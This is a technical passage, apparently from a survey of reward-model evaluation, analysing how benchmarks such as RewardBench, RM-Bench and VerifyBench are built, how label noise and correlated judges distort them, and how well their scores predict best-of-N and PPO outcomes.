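Some changes follow a fixed template, such as adding ten quotation marks on each side of the text. Others imitate ordinary noise, including paraphrases and typos. A third group is specific to a subject. In the programming items, for instance, Wu and colleagues added the comment "# bad" after every line of the correct program and "# good" after every line of the wrong one.

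Wu and colleagues tested seven leading reward models that return a score and three language models that compare answers. Accuracy dropped for both types, in some cases to below 50%. Of the seven reward models, the one that was most accurate on the original items lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes. That is weaker evidence if the top models had similar accuracy on the original items. The table gives average results, in percent and percentage points, for a reward model that Wu and colleagues trained themselves in the standard way.

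| RewardBench section | Original items | Altered items | Drop from paraphrasing | Drop from other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 5.0 | 15.9 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 6.6 | 17.1 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 11.8 | 9.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 4.9 | 21.9 |

Not all of these drops come from artifacts in RewardBench. Typing errors would lower a brittle reward model's score even on a perfectly built benchmark, and the "# good" comments introduce a misleading clue. The format swap is different because it reverses a clue that the original items contained. Paraphrasing is also informative because the same model, Llama-3-70B, reworded both answers, which made their styles more alike. The drop of about 5 to 12 points roughly indicates how much the original scores depended on wording, though paraphrasing can also blur or introduce an error.

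Wu and colleagues then trained a second reward model to give an answer $y$ and its paraphrase $\tilde{y}$ similar scores. For an answer with human rating $s$, the training minimizes

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2$$

where $\alpha$, usually set to 10, controls how heavily a difference between the two scores counts. The second model scored 2 to 6 points lower than the standard one on the original items in every section. On the altered items it scored higher in every section except Safety. In Chat, for example, it got 90.5% on the original items, against 93.6% for the standard model, but 82.6% on the altered ones, against 78.3%. RewardBench alone would have favoured the standard model. Yet when Wu and colleagues used both to select or train on answers, a language model acting as judge preferred the results from the second one, in up to 59% of cases.

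A builder who plants errors in answers can add a control by making edits that leave the answer true. Li and colleagues put single errors into machine-written captions, and every scorer they tested preferred the original to its faulty copy at least 93% of the time. They then made edits that kept the captions accurate. A scorer that responded only to false statements should choose the original about half the time, and their smaller head did so in 51.2% of cases. The larger one chose it in only 29.1%. A third scorer, which measured the text's probability under a language model, chose the original 91% of the time, so much of this scorer's success on the planted errors may have come from detecting the edit rather than the error.

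Even the smaller head, which passed this control, was little help with natural errors. It could distinguish a caption from a copy with one mistake added, but when it was used to choose among 16 captions a model had written normally, the chosen captions were no more accurate than the model's default caption.

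## Whether a close rejected answer is really worse

Making a rejected answer more like the chosen one removes surface giveaways, but it also makes the label less reliable. For example, *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) used language models to score long research reports on a 100-point scale, labelled the highest-scoring report as chosen, and dropped any pair more than 10 points apart to keep the test difficult.

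Suppose a judge's scores typically miss a report's true quality by 5 points, independently for each report. The judge would almost never misorder two reports that truly differ by 20 points, but it would misorder reports 10 points apart about 8% of the time and reports 3 points apart about 34% of the time. Keeping only close pairs therefore selects the pairs the judge is most likely to get wrong. The builders also had three annotators with doctoral-level training rank the reports for each task and settle disagreements by discussion.

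### What label errors do to a perfect reward model

If each rejected answer has a chance $\epsilon$ of really being better than the chosen one, independently of the others, a reward model that always recognizes the better answer will pass a share of items equal to

$$(1-\epsilon)^{k-1}$$

When the chance is 5%, this perfect reward model scores 95% on pairs but only about 86% on best-of-4. The table gives its scores in percent.

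| Chance that a rejected answer is really better | Pairs | Best-of-4 | Best-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 97 | 91 |
| 5% | 95 | 86 | 63 |
| 10% | 90 | 73 | 39 |

It is reasonable to assume that errors are independent when each comes from a different rejected answer. But if the errors come from a bad chosen answer, all three rejected answers may be better than it. If they are, the 5% of comparisons that are wrong all belong to the same 5% of items, and the perfect reward model scores 95% on best-of-4, as it does on pairwise comparisons.

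Random labeling errors on pairs do little harm to a ranking. With 5% of labels wrong, a reward model that is right on 90% of pairs would score 86%, and one that is right on 80% would score 77%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 9, but the order stays the same. Errors do more damage when some reward models share them.

### How often the labels look wrong

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, whose first author also worked on RewardBench 2, looks for wrong labels by comparing the answers of 114 models on nearly 21,000 items. For each item, it fits two curves relating a model's general ability to its chance of agreeing with the label. For a very strong model, that chance is 100% on one curve and 0% on the other. If the second curve fits better, the audit flags the item. GPT-5.4 classified 81% of the flagged items as mislabelled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the unflagged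 items.

| Benchmark and subset | Flagged items (%) |
|---|---|
| RewardBench, Reasoning | under 1 |
| RM-Bench, mathematics | 1–3 |
| RewardBench 2, Safety | 7 |
| RewardBench 2, Math | 9 |
| RewardBench 2, Factuality | 10 |
| RewardBench 2, Focus | 10 |
| RM-Bench, chat, easy cells | 15 |
| RewardBench 2, Precise Instruction Following | 21 |
| RM-Bench, chat, hard cells | 32 |

The two RM-Bench chat rows are the most informative, because they contain the same planted errors. In the hard cells, the correct answer has the plainer style, and Liu and colleagues treat a failure there as a sign of bias. The audit suggests that some of these failures are defensible, since a detailed answer with one small mistake may help the user more than a single correct sentence. However, strong models may share a preference for detail, and GPT-5.4 may have it too. The audit also flagged six items in GPQA Diamond,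 where it assumes the expert-written labels are right. On those items, weaker models seemed to guess, while stronger ones chose the same plausible wrong answer.

Sometimes the rejected answer no longer contains the planted fault. One RM-Bench prompt asks for an implementation of Timsort, a sorting algorithm, in the programming language Lean 4. Each concise answer is a single sentence about splitting a list into runs and sorting them, with none of the requested code. The chosen answer describes merging the runs with "a merge sort-like approach", and the rejected one with "a divide-and-conquer approach". Merge sort is a divide-and-conquer method, so the rejected answer is not wrong.

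A human check of RewardBench was more reassuring. For *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), doctoral students relabelled 50 of the items that ten leading models most often got wrong, and their majority vote matched the original label on 98% of them. With only 50 items, the true error rate could still be as high as about 11%. The ten models may also have missed these items mostly because the models were too weak, whereas the audit looks for items where stronger models agree with the label less often than weaker ones do.

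Wrong labels can also distort the top of a leaderboard. On the flagged preference items, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model in the RewardBench 2 paper, agreed with the label 78% of the time, against 38% for other reward models. In a domain with 10% wrong labels, that difference alone would give it a 4-point advantage. The audit suggests that the model may have trained on data that overlaps with the benchmarks, or that its developers may have tuned it to them, but the evidence can't distinguish between these explanations.

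### What agreement between judges leaves out

The usual way to guard against wrong labels is to use more than one judge. RewardBench 2 kept items in its Factuality domain only when GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed on the labels, which removed around 30% of them. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also changes which errors the benchmark contains.

Suppose half of the candidate items have blatant errors and half have subtle ones. Two judges each label 98% of the blatant items and 75% of the subtle ones correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 4% of the blatant items and 37.5% of the subtle ones. Discarding the disagreements reduces the share of subtle items from 50% to 39%. It also keeps the 6% of subtle items that both judges mislabel, which make up 10% of the subtle items that remain.

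In reality, judges' mistakes are not independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. If every pair of n judges has the same error correlation $\rho$, they are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. For ten judges this gives 3.5, the figure that Hossain and colleagues report. Two judges are worth about 1.7, and no number of them would be worth more than 4.8. In the example above, a correlation of 0.21 would raise the share of wrong labels among the remaining subtle items from 10% to about 14%.

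Choosing better judges doesn't necessarily help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or underlying architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. Using judges from two companies, as RewardBench 2 does, should reduce this correlation, but Hossain and colleagues found strongly correlated errors even between frontier judges from different providers.

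When both judges make the same factual error, the benchmark rewards models that share the error and penalizes models that get the fact right. Some RewardBench 2 results fit this pattern. Reward models trained on the Tulu preference data did better on Factuality than those trained on Skywork's data, possibly because GPT-4o labelled both Factuality and the Tulu data. The Tulu data may instead teach more about facts, and Malik and colleagues did not test which explanation is right.

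The filter gave Claude no obvious advantage. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had picked the chosen answer as the most accurate in every item that passed the filter, yet as a judge on the finished test it scored only 73.3% on Factuality, 17th of the 21 leading models. One likely reason is that the test asked which answer was best, or asked for separate ratings, instead of asking which was most accurate. The result also shows how much a judge's verdict can depend on the question.

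Wang and colleagues face the same difficulty with the closest pairs in Plan-RewardBench, whose median scores differ by one point on a five-point scale. Such a pair could become a tie if one judge changed a rating. Wang and colleagues send tied cases to a second review and use separate models to generate the transcripts and to judge them. People can catch a mistake that all the models share. But Malik and colleagues checked every item in RewardBench 2's Math domain by hand, and the audit still flagged 13 of the 149 it examined.

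### When an answer has to do two things

A program can check whether an answer obeys a rule such as "use no letter u", but the labels in Precise Instruction Following may still be open to dispute. Malik and colleagues built it by adding a rule to a real user's question, after checking by hand that the rule suited the question. They combined one answer that obeyed the rule with three that broke it. One prompt asks for the root meaning of "politics" with an emoji at the end of every sentence. The rejected answers explain the Greek origin well, but most of their sentences have no emoji.

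Each answer should both answer the question and obey a rule, such as an instruction to use emojis. A reward model that scored an excellent explanation without emojis above a muddled one with them would fail the item, even though it differed from the benchmark's builders only in how it weighted these two goals.

Malik and colleagues took all four answers from the same model, which keeps their general quality similar. But a rule that makes good writing difficult can still spoil the chosen answer, so they dropped the strictest rules about individual words, such as one requiring each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. They also checked by hand that obeying the rule had not made the chosen answer worse.

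Even so, the audit flagged 23 of the 112 items it examined, a larger share than in any other domain of RewardBench 2. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* describes a common failure in which the chosen answer follows an instruction literally but the rejected one better fits its intent. Strong models may also be poor at checking letters and counts, so some of the flagged labels may be right. If all the flagged labels were wrong, a perfect reward model would score only 79% in this domain, and the top model's 66.3% would be closer to the maximum than it seems.

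### Worse for whom

For many prompts, people disagree about which answer is better because they want different things. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that most disagreements between people who label preference data came from causes such as vague prompts or differing tastes in style. The paper argues that reward-model training is wrong to treat disagreement as random noise around one correct preference, as it usually does.

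Some of the label noise reported in preference datasets could be real differences in taste. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of noisy labels at 3.6% in HelpSteer, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, three public collections of human judgements. If every pair had one right answer, 48% noise would mean that SHP's labels were almost random.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on such differences. Each of its 2,830 questions comes with about five points that a particular user wants the answer to cover. Gemini-3-Flash wrote the chosen answer to address these points and the rejected answer to avoid them. Human annotators rated every answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the range of average ratings across the three subject areas.

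| Quality | Chosen answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
| Helpfulness | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |
| Meeting this user's needs | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |

The chosen and rejected answers differ by far the most in how well they meet the user's needs. But the rejected answers are also slightly worse in general, by 0.3 to 0.7 points, so a reward model can get some pairs right without any information about the user.

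The main test gives the reward model no information about the user. Gemini-3-Flash scored highest, with 72.4% on arts and entertainment, 75.9% on lifestyle and 75.5% on society and culture, though it had written the answers. The best dedicated reward model, internlm2-7b-reward, scored 66.0%, 71.7% and 75.0% in the same categories. When given the user's list of points, Gemini-3-Flash scored between 97.8% and 99.1%, so the labels are consistent with the lists.

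A reward model given no information about a user cannot be expected to identify what that user wants, though Ma and colleagues interpret the gap as a failure to personalize. The model's score mainly measures how often users want what most people would want. In one example, the user wanted advice on talking to a supervisor and the rejected answer covered only technical matters, so many readers would have preferred the chosen answer anyway.

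A fairer test of personalization gives the reward model the user's earlier questions. Adding them lowered the scores of ordinary reward models, which had not learned to use them. When a separate model first used the history to list the user's likely preferences, the scores recovered and were often higher than without any history.

Style may account for part of the above-chance scores. Simple classifiers trained on other pairs from the benchmark, using only features such as sentence length or the frequency of common function words, got 61% to 65% of the pairs right. But rewording all the answers changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most 2.1 points, so those models probably did not depend much on exact phrasing.

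### Putting the preference into the prompt

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) avoids making the reward model guess which answer is better. Each of its 1,097 items starts with four answers to the same request, written in clearly different styles. The styles vary in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure, each on five levels, and any two of the four styles differ by at least 8 levels in total. A language model then reads all four answers and writes a new prompt for each, describing a situation in which that answer fits best.

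In one item, about armed robbery, a short, formal definition suits a user preparing legal documents, while a long, chatty explanation suits one planning a safety workshop for teenagers. Each of the item's four answers is the chosen one for its own prompt and a rejected one for the other three, so no answer is worse in itself. A reward model that ignored the prompt and always scored the same style highest would get exactly 50% of pairs and 25% of best-of-4 comparisons right. Reusing the answers this way protects the benchmark against the artifacts that make other rejected answers easy to spot.

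Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the highest pairwise accuracy, 69.97%, and scored 49.16% on best-of-4. The much larger Qwen3-235B, which ranked the four answers together, got 69.77% and 49.27%. With normally distributed scores, a pairwise accuracy of 70% already implies about 47% on best-of-4, so the drop from pairs to best-of-4 doesn't support Zhou and Li's conclusion that reward models struggle when there are several candidates.

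Zhou and Li also reworded each prompt twice. The Skywork model ranked the four answers identically under all three wordings 58% of the time, while Qwen3-235B did so only 16% of the time. Consistency needs to be considered alongside accuracy, because a model that ignored the prompt would rank the answers the same way every time.

A label in RMGAP is valid only if its prompt singles out one answer. Two language models reviewed the answers and prompts, a third settled disagreements, and people inspected a random 20% of the data. That inspection does not measure how often people would pick the intended answer. Without that measurement, we can't tell how much of the remaining 51% on best-of-4 comes from reward-model errors.

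### Objective faults or human preferences

Malik and colleagues tested for objective faults because preference labels determine whose taste developers optimize for, often implicitly. An objective fault, such as a wrong sum, doesn't depend on taste, and anyone can check the label later. They wanted to avoid favouring particular groups, and they left contested categories, such as requests for the model to act human, out of the Safety domain. Preference labels can also reward the wrong things. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* cites earlier findings that both people and language models give too little weight to factual accuracy and too much to surface features.

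The argument for human preference labels is that much of what people ask for has no objectively right answer. A benchmark limited to checkable faults cannot test whether a reward model recognizes a moving poem or a tactful email. Labels from real users also reflect how users weigh trade-offs that benchmark builders would otherwise have to settle themselves, such as whether a missing emoji matters more than a clear explanation. Besides checkable problems, PPE, the benchmark by Frick and colleagues, has about 16,000 pairs with human labels from Chatbot Arena, according to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025).

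The two kinds of label agree on which reward models are bad, but they agree less on which are best. Across the 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues compared, RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.95 with scores on PPE's checkable problems and 0.89 with scores on its human preferences. Without three very weak models, the correlations fall to about 0.81 and 0.46. The remaining 14 models were within 4 points of one another on human preferences, so small random differences could have reordered many of them.

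A builder who uses preference labels has to decide what to do with pairs on which people are split. These pairs can still be useful for training, where errors average out over many examples. But in a benchmark, each pair is scored as having one right answer, so a reward model loses credit if it prefers the answer that the other half of the people chose.

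## How many, how varied and how hard the rejected answers should be

A benchmark with correct labels and no surface giveaways can still be a poor predictor of how useful a reward model will be. Two studies tested which kinds of rejected answers improve the prediction. In both, researchers used a set of reward models to select answers and train policies, then checked which benchmark designs ranked the reward models in an order similar to the measured results.

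### Measuring how much improvement a reward model loses

The 2025 study by Kim and colleagues tests 14 reward models, nine that score whole solutions and five that score each step. Two small policy models, MetaMATH-Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B-Instruct, each generated 1,024 solutions to every problem in MATH500. Kim and colleagues then used each reward model to select the highest-scoring solution from sets of up to 1,024, and checked whether the selected solutions were correct.

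A larger n moves the selected answers further from what the policy would normally write. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures this distance between two distributions, and for best-of-n sampling it has a simple formula. Kim and colleagues plot the results against its square root, x, and fit a curve of the form $x(\alpha - \beta x)$, which can rise and then fall. If f is the curve for choosing by the true reward and g is the curve for choosing by the reward model, their measure is

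$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}, \qquad x = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}, \qquad D_{\text{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

where k is the value of x at the largest n. A γ of 0 means that the reward model selects as well as the true reward would. A γ of 1 usually means that its choices are no better than random ones.

For example, if $f(x) = 0.30x - 0.05x^2$ and $g(x) = 0.20x - 0.06x^2$, the reward model's choices improve accuracy by at most 17 percentage points, when n is about 43. At n = 1,024, the gain falls to 13 points, while perfect selection would gain 43 points. The resulting γ is 0.53.

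Kim and colleagues call γ the degree of overoptimization, but it is closer to the share of possible improvement that a reward model fails to achieve. A reward model can have a high γ without ever overoptimizing. If its choices always gained half as much as perfect selection, γ would be 0.50 even though accuracy never fell.

With accuracy as the true reward, γ ranged from 0.42 to 0.99 for the first policy. Computing γ takes over 500,000 scores per reward model, so a small benchmark that predicted it would save a lot of work.

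### Sixteen ways to test the same problems

Kim and colleagues built 16 benchmark designs from the MATH500 problems. They varied who wrote the chosen and rejected solutions, how many there were, and how the results were scored. For each design they calculated r², the share of the variation in γ explained by a straight-line fit to the benchmark scores. The table shows five of the designs, all scored by whether the chosen solution beats every rejected one.

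| Chosen solution | Rejected solutions | r², MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | r², Llama3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | One from GPT-4 without preference training | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One from GPT-4o in three styles | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.92 | 0.74 |
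| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.80 |

The first row shows the design of RewardBench's mathematics pairs. On these, the reward model Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b scored 95.1% and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 66.4%. But when the two picked from 64 solutions by MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, Oasst's choices were right 26.2% of the time and Qwen's 52.8%. The design in the last row, which resembles RewardMATH, also ranks Qwen higher, with 59.4% to Oasst's 7.0%.

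Most of the improvement in r² came from changing the style of the chosen solution and the source of the rejected one together. For the first policy, r² was 0.03 with a human-written chosen solution and a rejected one from GPT-4. Taking the rejected solution from a random model instead raised r² to 0.25. Having GPT-4o rewrite the chosen solution, but keeping the GPT-4 rejected one, raised it to 0.18. Making both changes raised it to 0.82.

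When GPT-4o rewrote the human solutions, Oasst's accuracy against the same rejected solutions fell from 95.1% to 20.2%. Kim and colleagues suspect a length bias, since the human solutions were much shorter. The accuracy of GRM-Gemma-2B, another weak reward model, rose from 66.9% to 98.4%. The rewriting removed one difference in style, but the solutions still differed enough to produce very high and very low scores that had little to do with mathematics.

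Adding more rejected solutions helped less. For the first policy, going from one to three raised r² by about 0.10, and going from three to nine added another 0.02. Some of these differences could be due to chance, because there were only 14 reward models. The 95% confidence interval around 0.82 runs from about 0.52 to 0.94. However, the designs ranked the same reward models, so the comparison is more reliable than separate intervals suggest. More solutions also helped with the second policy.

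### One source or many

A builder who takes all the rejected answers from one model risks picking a model that works poorly. When the chosen solution was GPT-4o's rewrite and one model supplied all the rejected solutions, r² for the first policy was 0.50 with Gemma2-27B, 0.68 with Qwen1.5-7B, 0.70 with DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.75 with Mixtral-8x7B. A random mix of models gave a higher r², 0.82, and a second random draw came within 0.001 of that.

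Restyled copies did worst. Kim and colleagues made them as in RM-Bench, so all three contain the same mistake. One prompt asks for the smallest k that makes 240k a perfect cube. The correct answer is 900, but all three versions say 450 because of the same error in the exponent of 2. Wrong solutions from three different models gave 120, 225 and 3. A reward model that misses the error behind 450 in one style will probably miss it in the others, so two of the three comparisons add little.

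The figure for restyled copies may also be low partly because all the copies came from GPT-4o. Kim and colleagues did not test this by using three separate mistakes by GPT-4o. Differences in length between the styles do not seem to explain the low figure, since r² fell from 0.41 in the full grid of three chosen and three rejected versions to 0.34 when they compared only answers in the same style.

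Replacing the restyled rejected answers in that grid with answers from three models raised r² to 0.68, even though the chosen answers were still copies. When the chosen answers also came from different models, r² rose to 0.89. Restyled copies can still help measure a bias toward style, as in RM-Bench, but they are a poor substitute for rejected answers that contain different mistakes.

### The closest fit to γ did not predict PPO best

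The scoring method also mattered. With one chosen and nine rejected solutions, requiring the chosen one to beat all nine gave an r² of 0.94 with γ, while averaging the nine comparisons gave 0.85. With three chosen and three rejected solutions, the figures were 0.94 and 0.89.

Strict scoring also predicted best-of-N results well, but PPO results less well. One design had an r² of nearly 0.9 with γ but only 0.74 with accuracy after PPO, while another reached more than 0.83 with accuracy after PPO. Kim and colleagues think this is because best-of-N sampling uses only the top-scoring answer, whereas PPO learns from the scores of all the answers. They recommend using γ to check a benchmark, but not designing the benchmark to fit γ as closely as possible.

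The evidence for this difference is weak. Kim and colleagues ran PPO on the first policy with only ten of the reward models, and the trained policies' accuracies ranged from 26.0% to 30.2%. With 500 problems, each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points. Best-of-64 results varied far more, from 26.2% to 56.2%, which makes it easier to see whether a benchmark predicts them. Part of the high correlation between γ and best-of-64 on MATH500 also arises because γ is calculated from best-of-n results on the same problems.

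### Code and safety

Kim and colleagues tried a similar design outside mathematics, with nine reward models. They collected three chosen and three rejected answers per prompt and averaged the results over all nine chosen-rejected pairs. Five models wrote the programming answers and nine wrote the safety answers. Four of those nine were weaker models, included because the others too rarely wrote harmful answers. To see how well the scores predicted performance, they had each reward model pick from 16 answers by Llama3-8B-Instruct to each prompt from other datasets.

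For programming, the new design predicted the results better than RewardBench or RM-Bench did. For safety, its r² was not statistically significant, but its rank correlation was above 0.6. RM-Bench's safety scores had a strong negative correlation with the results, so the reward models it ranked highest tended to select worse answers.

The safety result is weaker evidence than the programming one. With nine reward models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.7 to be significant at the 5% level. Also, GPT-4o-mini decided whether each selected answer was a refusal, and Kim and colleagues attribute some of the instability to its judgements.

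### Ten reward models with known amounts of noise

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) controlled the reward models' errors by training ten models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same preference data, with a different share of the labels flipped for each. Each model took a turn as the "golden" reward model, whose scores counted as true quality, while the other nine acted as imperfect substitutes, giving 90 pairs.

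Wen and colleagues wanted to predict policy regret, which is how far a policy trained on a substitute falls short of the best policy available within a given distance of the starting model. Finding that best policy is impractical, so they compared the policy with one trained on the golden reward model using the same settings:

$$\text{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is the average golden reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ is the policy optimized for the substitute, and $\pi^*$ is the policy optimized for the golden model. If $\pi_0$ averages 2.0, $\pi$ averages 4.1 and $\pi^*$ averages 5.0, the NDR is 0.70. NDR stands for "normalised drop ratio", but a higher value is better, and 1 means that $\pi$ matches the average golden reward of $\pi^*$.

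Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with NDR for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO. The PPO figure is quite uncertain. The main experiment used no KL penalty, but a separate test of different penalties found a correlation of 0.48 in the same setting. With a moderate penalty of 0.05, the correlation rose to 0.67.

Choosing the most accurate substitute helped but often did not give the best policy. The mean reciprocal rank of the resulting policies was 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO, compared with about 0.31 expected from choosing one of nine substitutes at random.

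Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy would predict if a reward model's score were the true reward plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed, the share of an increase in score that reflects a real improvement depends only on accuracy a. Their equations simplify to

$$\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2} = \sin^2\!\big(\pi(a - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

where $\sigma_r$ is the spread of the true rewards and $\sigma$ is the spread of the noise. At 60% accuracy, only about 10% of the increase would be real. At 75% it would be half, and at 90% about 90%.

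The best-of-N results did not always follow this curve. With one golden model, true quality hardly fell as selection became stronger, while with another it fell noticeably for nearly every substitute, even when accuracy was similar. If the errors were simple random noise, stronger selection would always bring some real improvement, so noise alone cannot explain a fall. Some of the errors must have been concentrated in the answers chosen under strong selection, and an average over ordinary pairs can miss those errors.

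### How good the two answers should be

If the errors that matter are in the answers a policy will end up producing, a benchmark should test answers of that quality. To examine this, Wen and colleagues generated many answers to each prompt, sorted them by golden reward and divided them into bins. They built test sets by drawing chosen answers from one bin and rejected answers from a lower one, then measured how well accuracy on each test set predicted NDR.

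The best combination depended on how the reward model would be used. Comparing middling answers with poor ones gave the highest correlations for best-of-N sampling, while comparing very good answers with middling ones worked better for PPO. Wen and colleagues suggest that this is because PPO changes the policy more, so that most of its answers eventually rank high by the starting policy's standards, and the reward model has to distinguish good answers from very good ones. Best-of-N sampling can only choose from what the starting policy writes, so errors about ordinary answers matter more.

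For the earlier question about Test and one-day cricket, a best-of-N benchmark might use a correct but rambling answer as the chosen one and an answer that confuses the two formats as the rejected one. For PPO, it might be better to make the rambling answer the rejected one and pair it with a clear, complete explanation. Such a pair is hard to build when answers are labelled only right or wrong, as in most mathematics benchmarks, because those labels cannot rank two correct answers.

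The quality of the answers mattered more than which model wrote them. Wen and colleagues expected that the policy's own answers might give the best predictions, as the argument for natural errors implies. Answers from Llama-3-8B, the policy in their experiments, gave the lowest correlation of four models for best-of-N (0.64, against 0.68 to 0.70) but the highest for PPO (0.65, against 0.53 to 0.60). Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between repeated samples, about 0.04.

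This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that the source of the rejected answers matters a lot. One likely reason is that Wen and colleagues' reward models shared a starting model and, apart from the flipped labels, their training data. They probably had similar preferences about length and format, so answers in an unusual style would have affected them all similarly. Kim and colleagues' reward models came from many developers, so the same answers could raise one model's score and lower another's. A public leaderboard is more like Kim and colleagues' experiment because it also compares models from many developers.

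The choice of prompts also affects how well a benchmark predicts best-of-N results. Accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with best-of-N results on mathematics, while accuracy on other kinds of prompts correlated at 0.24 to 0.34. Kim and colleagues used MATH500 both to build their benchmarks and to measure γ, so their correlations would be higher than a builder could expect on new subjects.

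### More answers or more prompts

Wen and colleagues also tested how many answers each prompt should have. Using five answers instead of two raised the correlation between accuracy and NDR from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. The correlation also depended less on which answers were drawn. Across 64 random draws, its spread fell from 0.039 to 0.015 for best-of-N.

Once there were five answers, the choice of ranking measure made little difference. Pairwise accuracy, mean reciprocal rank and several other measures gave correlations between 0.65 and 0.68 for best-of-N. The exception was calibration error, with a correlation of only 0.17. It measures whether the gap between two scores matches the chance that the higher-scoring answer is better.

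Five answers take more work to produce than two, so Wen and colleagues repeated the comparison with the total number of answers fixed. Using more answers for fewer prompts was generally better, though the advantage shrank as the total grew. One reason may be that more answers per prompt give more pairs to compare. With 2,000 answers in total, 1,000 prompts with two answers each give 1,000 pairs, while 400 prompts with five answers each give 4,000.

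The advantage was smaller when they fixed the labelling budget instead. They simulated annotators who sorted the answers by comparing two at a time and sometimes made mistakes. When two answers' true scores differed by 1, an annotator chose the better one about 88% of the time. For best-of-N, extra answers still helped, but on a small budget the benefit quickly shrank. For PPO there was no clear benefit.

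The right number of answers per prompt depends on how the builder gets the labels. If a program can check every answer, as in mathematics or programming, labeling takes almost no effort and many answers per prompt make sense. If people have to compare the answers, sorting five of them can take seven comparisons, which could instead label one pair on each of seven prompts. Covering more prompts may then be just as useful as adding answers to each one.

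### Keeping the items that models find hard

Another approach is to collect a large pool of answers and keep those that current models misjudge. VerifyBench-Hard, a test set from *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), shows a problem with this. It tests verifiers, which are programs or models that take a question, a reference answer and one attempt, and decide whether the attempt is correct.

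Yan and colleagues had 18 models write about 1.45 million answers, then asked five strong language models to judge them. They kept only answers on which the five split three to two, and people labelled a sample of these. Of the 1,000 answers in the finished set, 291 are right and 709 are wrong. The standard version, VerifyBench, has equal numbers of right and wrong answers and was not filtered by judge disagreement.

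When the five judges split three to two on an item, either two or three of them are right, so their average accuracy on such items must be between 40% and 60%, however good they are. The five averaged 91% on VerifyBench and 60.6% on VerifyBench-Hard. A few verdicts probably changed when Yan and colleagues reran the judges, which would explain the small excess over 60%.

| Verifier | Used to select the hard items | VerifyBench (%) | VerifyBench-Hard (%) |
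|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | No | 95.9 | 87.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 95.8 | 71.8 |
| GPT-4o | No | 93.2 | 72.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Yes | 92.4 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | No | 92.0 | 72.4 |
| Llama-4-Scout | Yes | 90.0 | 48.5 |
| math-verify, a rule-based program | No | 67.0 | 76.0 |
| Calling every answer wrong | No | 50.0 | 70.9 |

The filter puts the five models used in it at a disadvantage. Qwen3-4B scored lower than the much larger Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-72B on VerifyBench but higher than both on VerifyBench-Hard. Selection cannot explain every drop, since GPT-4o, which was not used in the filter, also lost about 20 points. Models outside the filter may still make some of the same mistakes as those in it.

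The filter also raised the share of wrong answers. Yan and colleagues found that larger models tend to accept wrong answers, so these are more common among the disputed ones. A verifier that rejected everything would score 70.9% on VerifyBench-Hard, higher than four of the five models used to select its questions. The larger share of wrong answers may be why math-verify did better on the hard set than on the standard one. Its accuracy on VerifyBench's text answers was close to 50%, as one would expect from a program that rejects most of them.

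The same problem can arise in reward-model benchmarks, as it did with LLMBar's filter. A builder can avoid much of it by selecting items with models that will not appear on the leaderboard. A builder could also test each model only on items selected because other models got them wrong, though each model would then face a slightly different test.

### What exam writers know about wrong options

People who write multiple-choice exams also have to decide how many wrong options, or distractors, to offer. Michael Rodriguez reviewed 80 years of research on this in 2005 and recommended three options in total, one correct and two plausible distractors, according to Ohio State University's *How Many Options Should a Multiple-choice Question Have?* (2018). More options did little to improve the test, and writers could rarely think of more than two good distractors.

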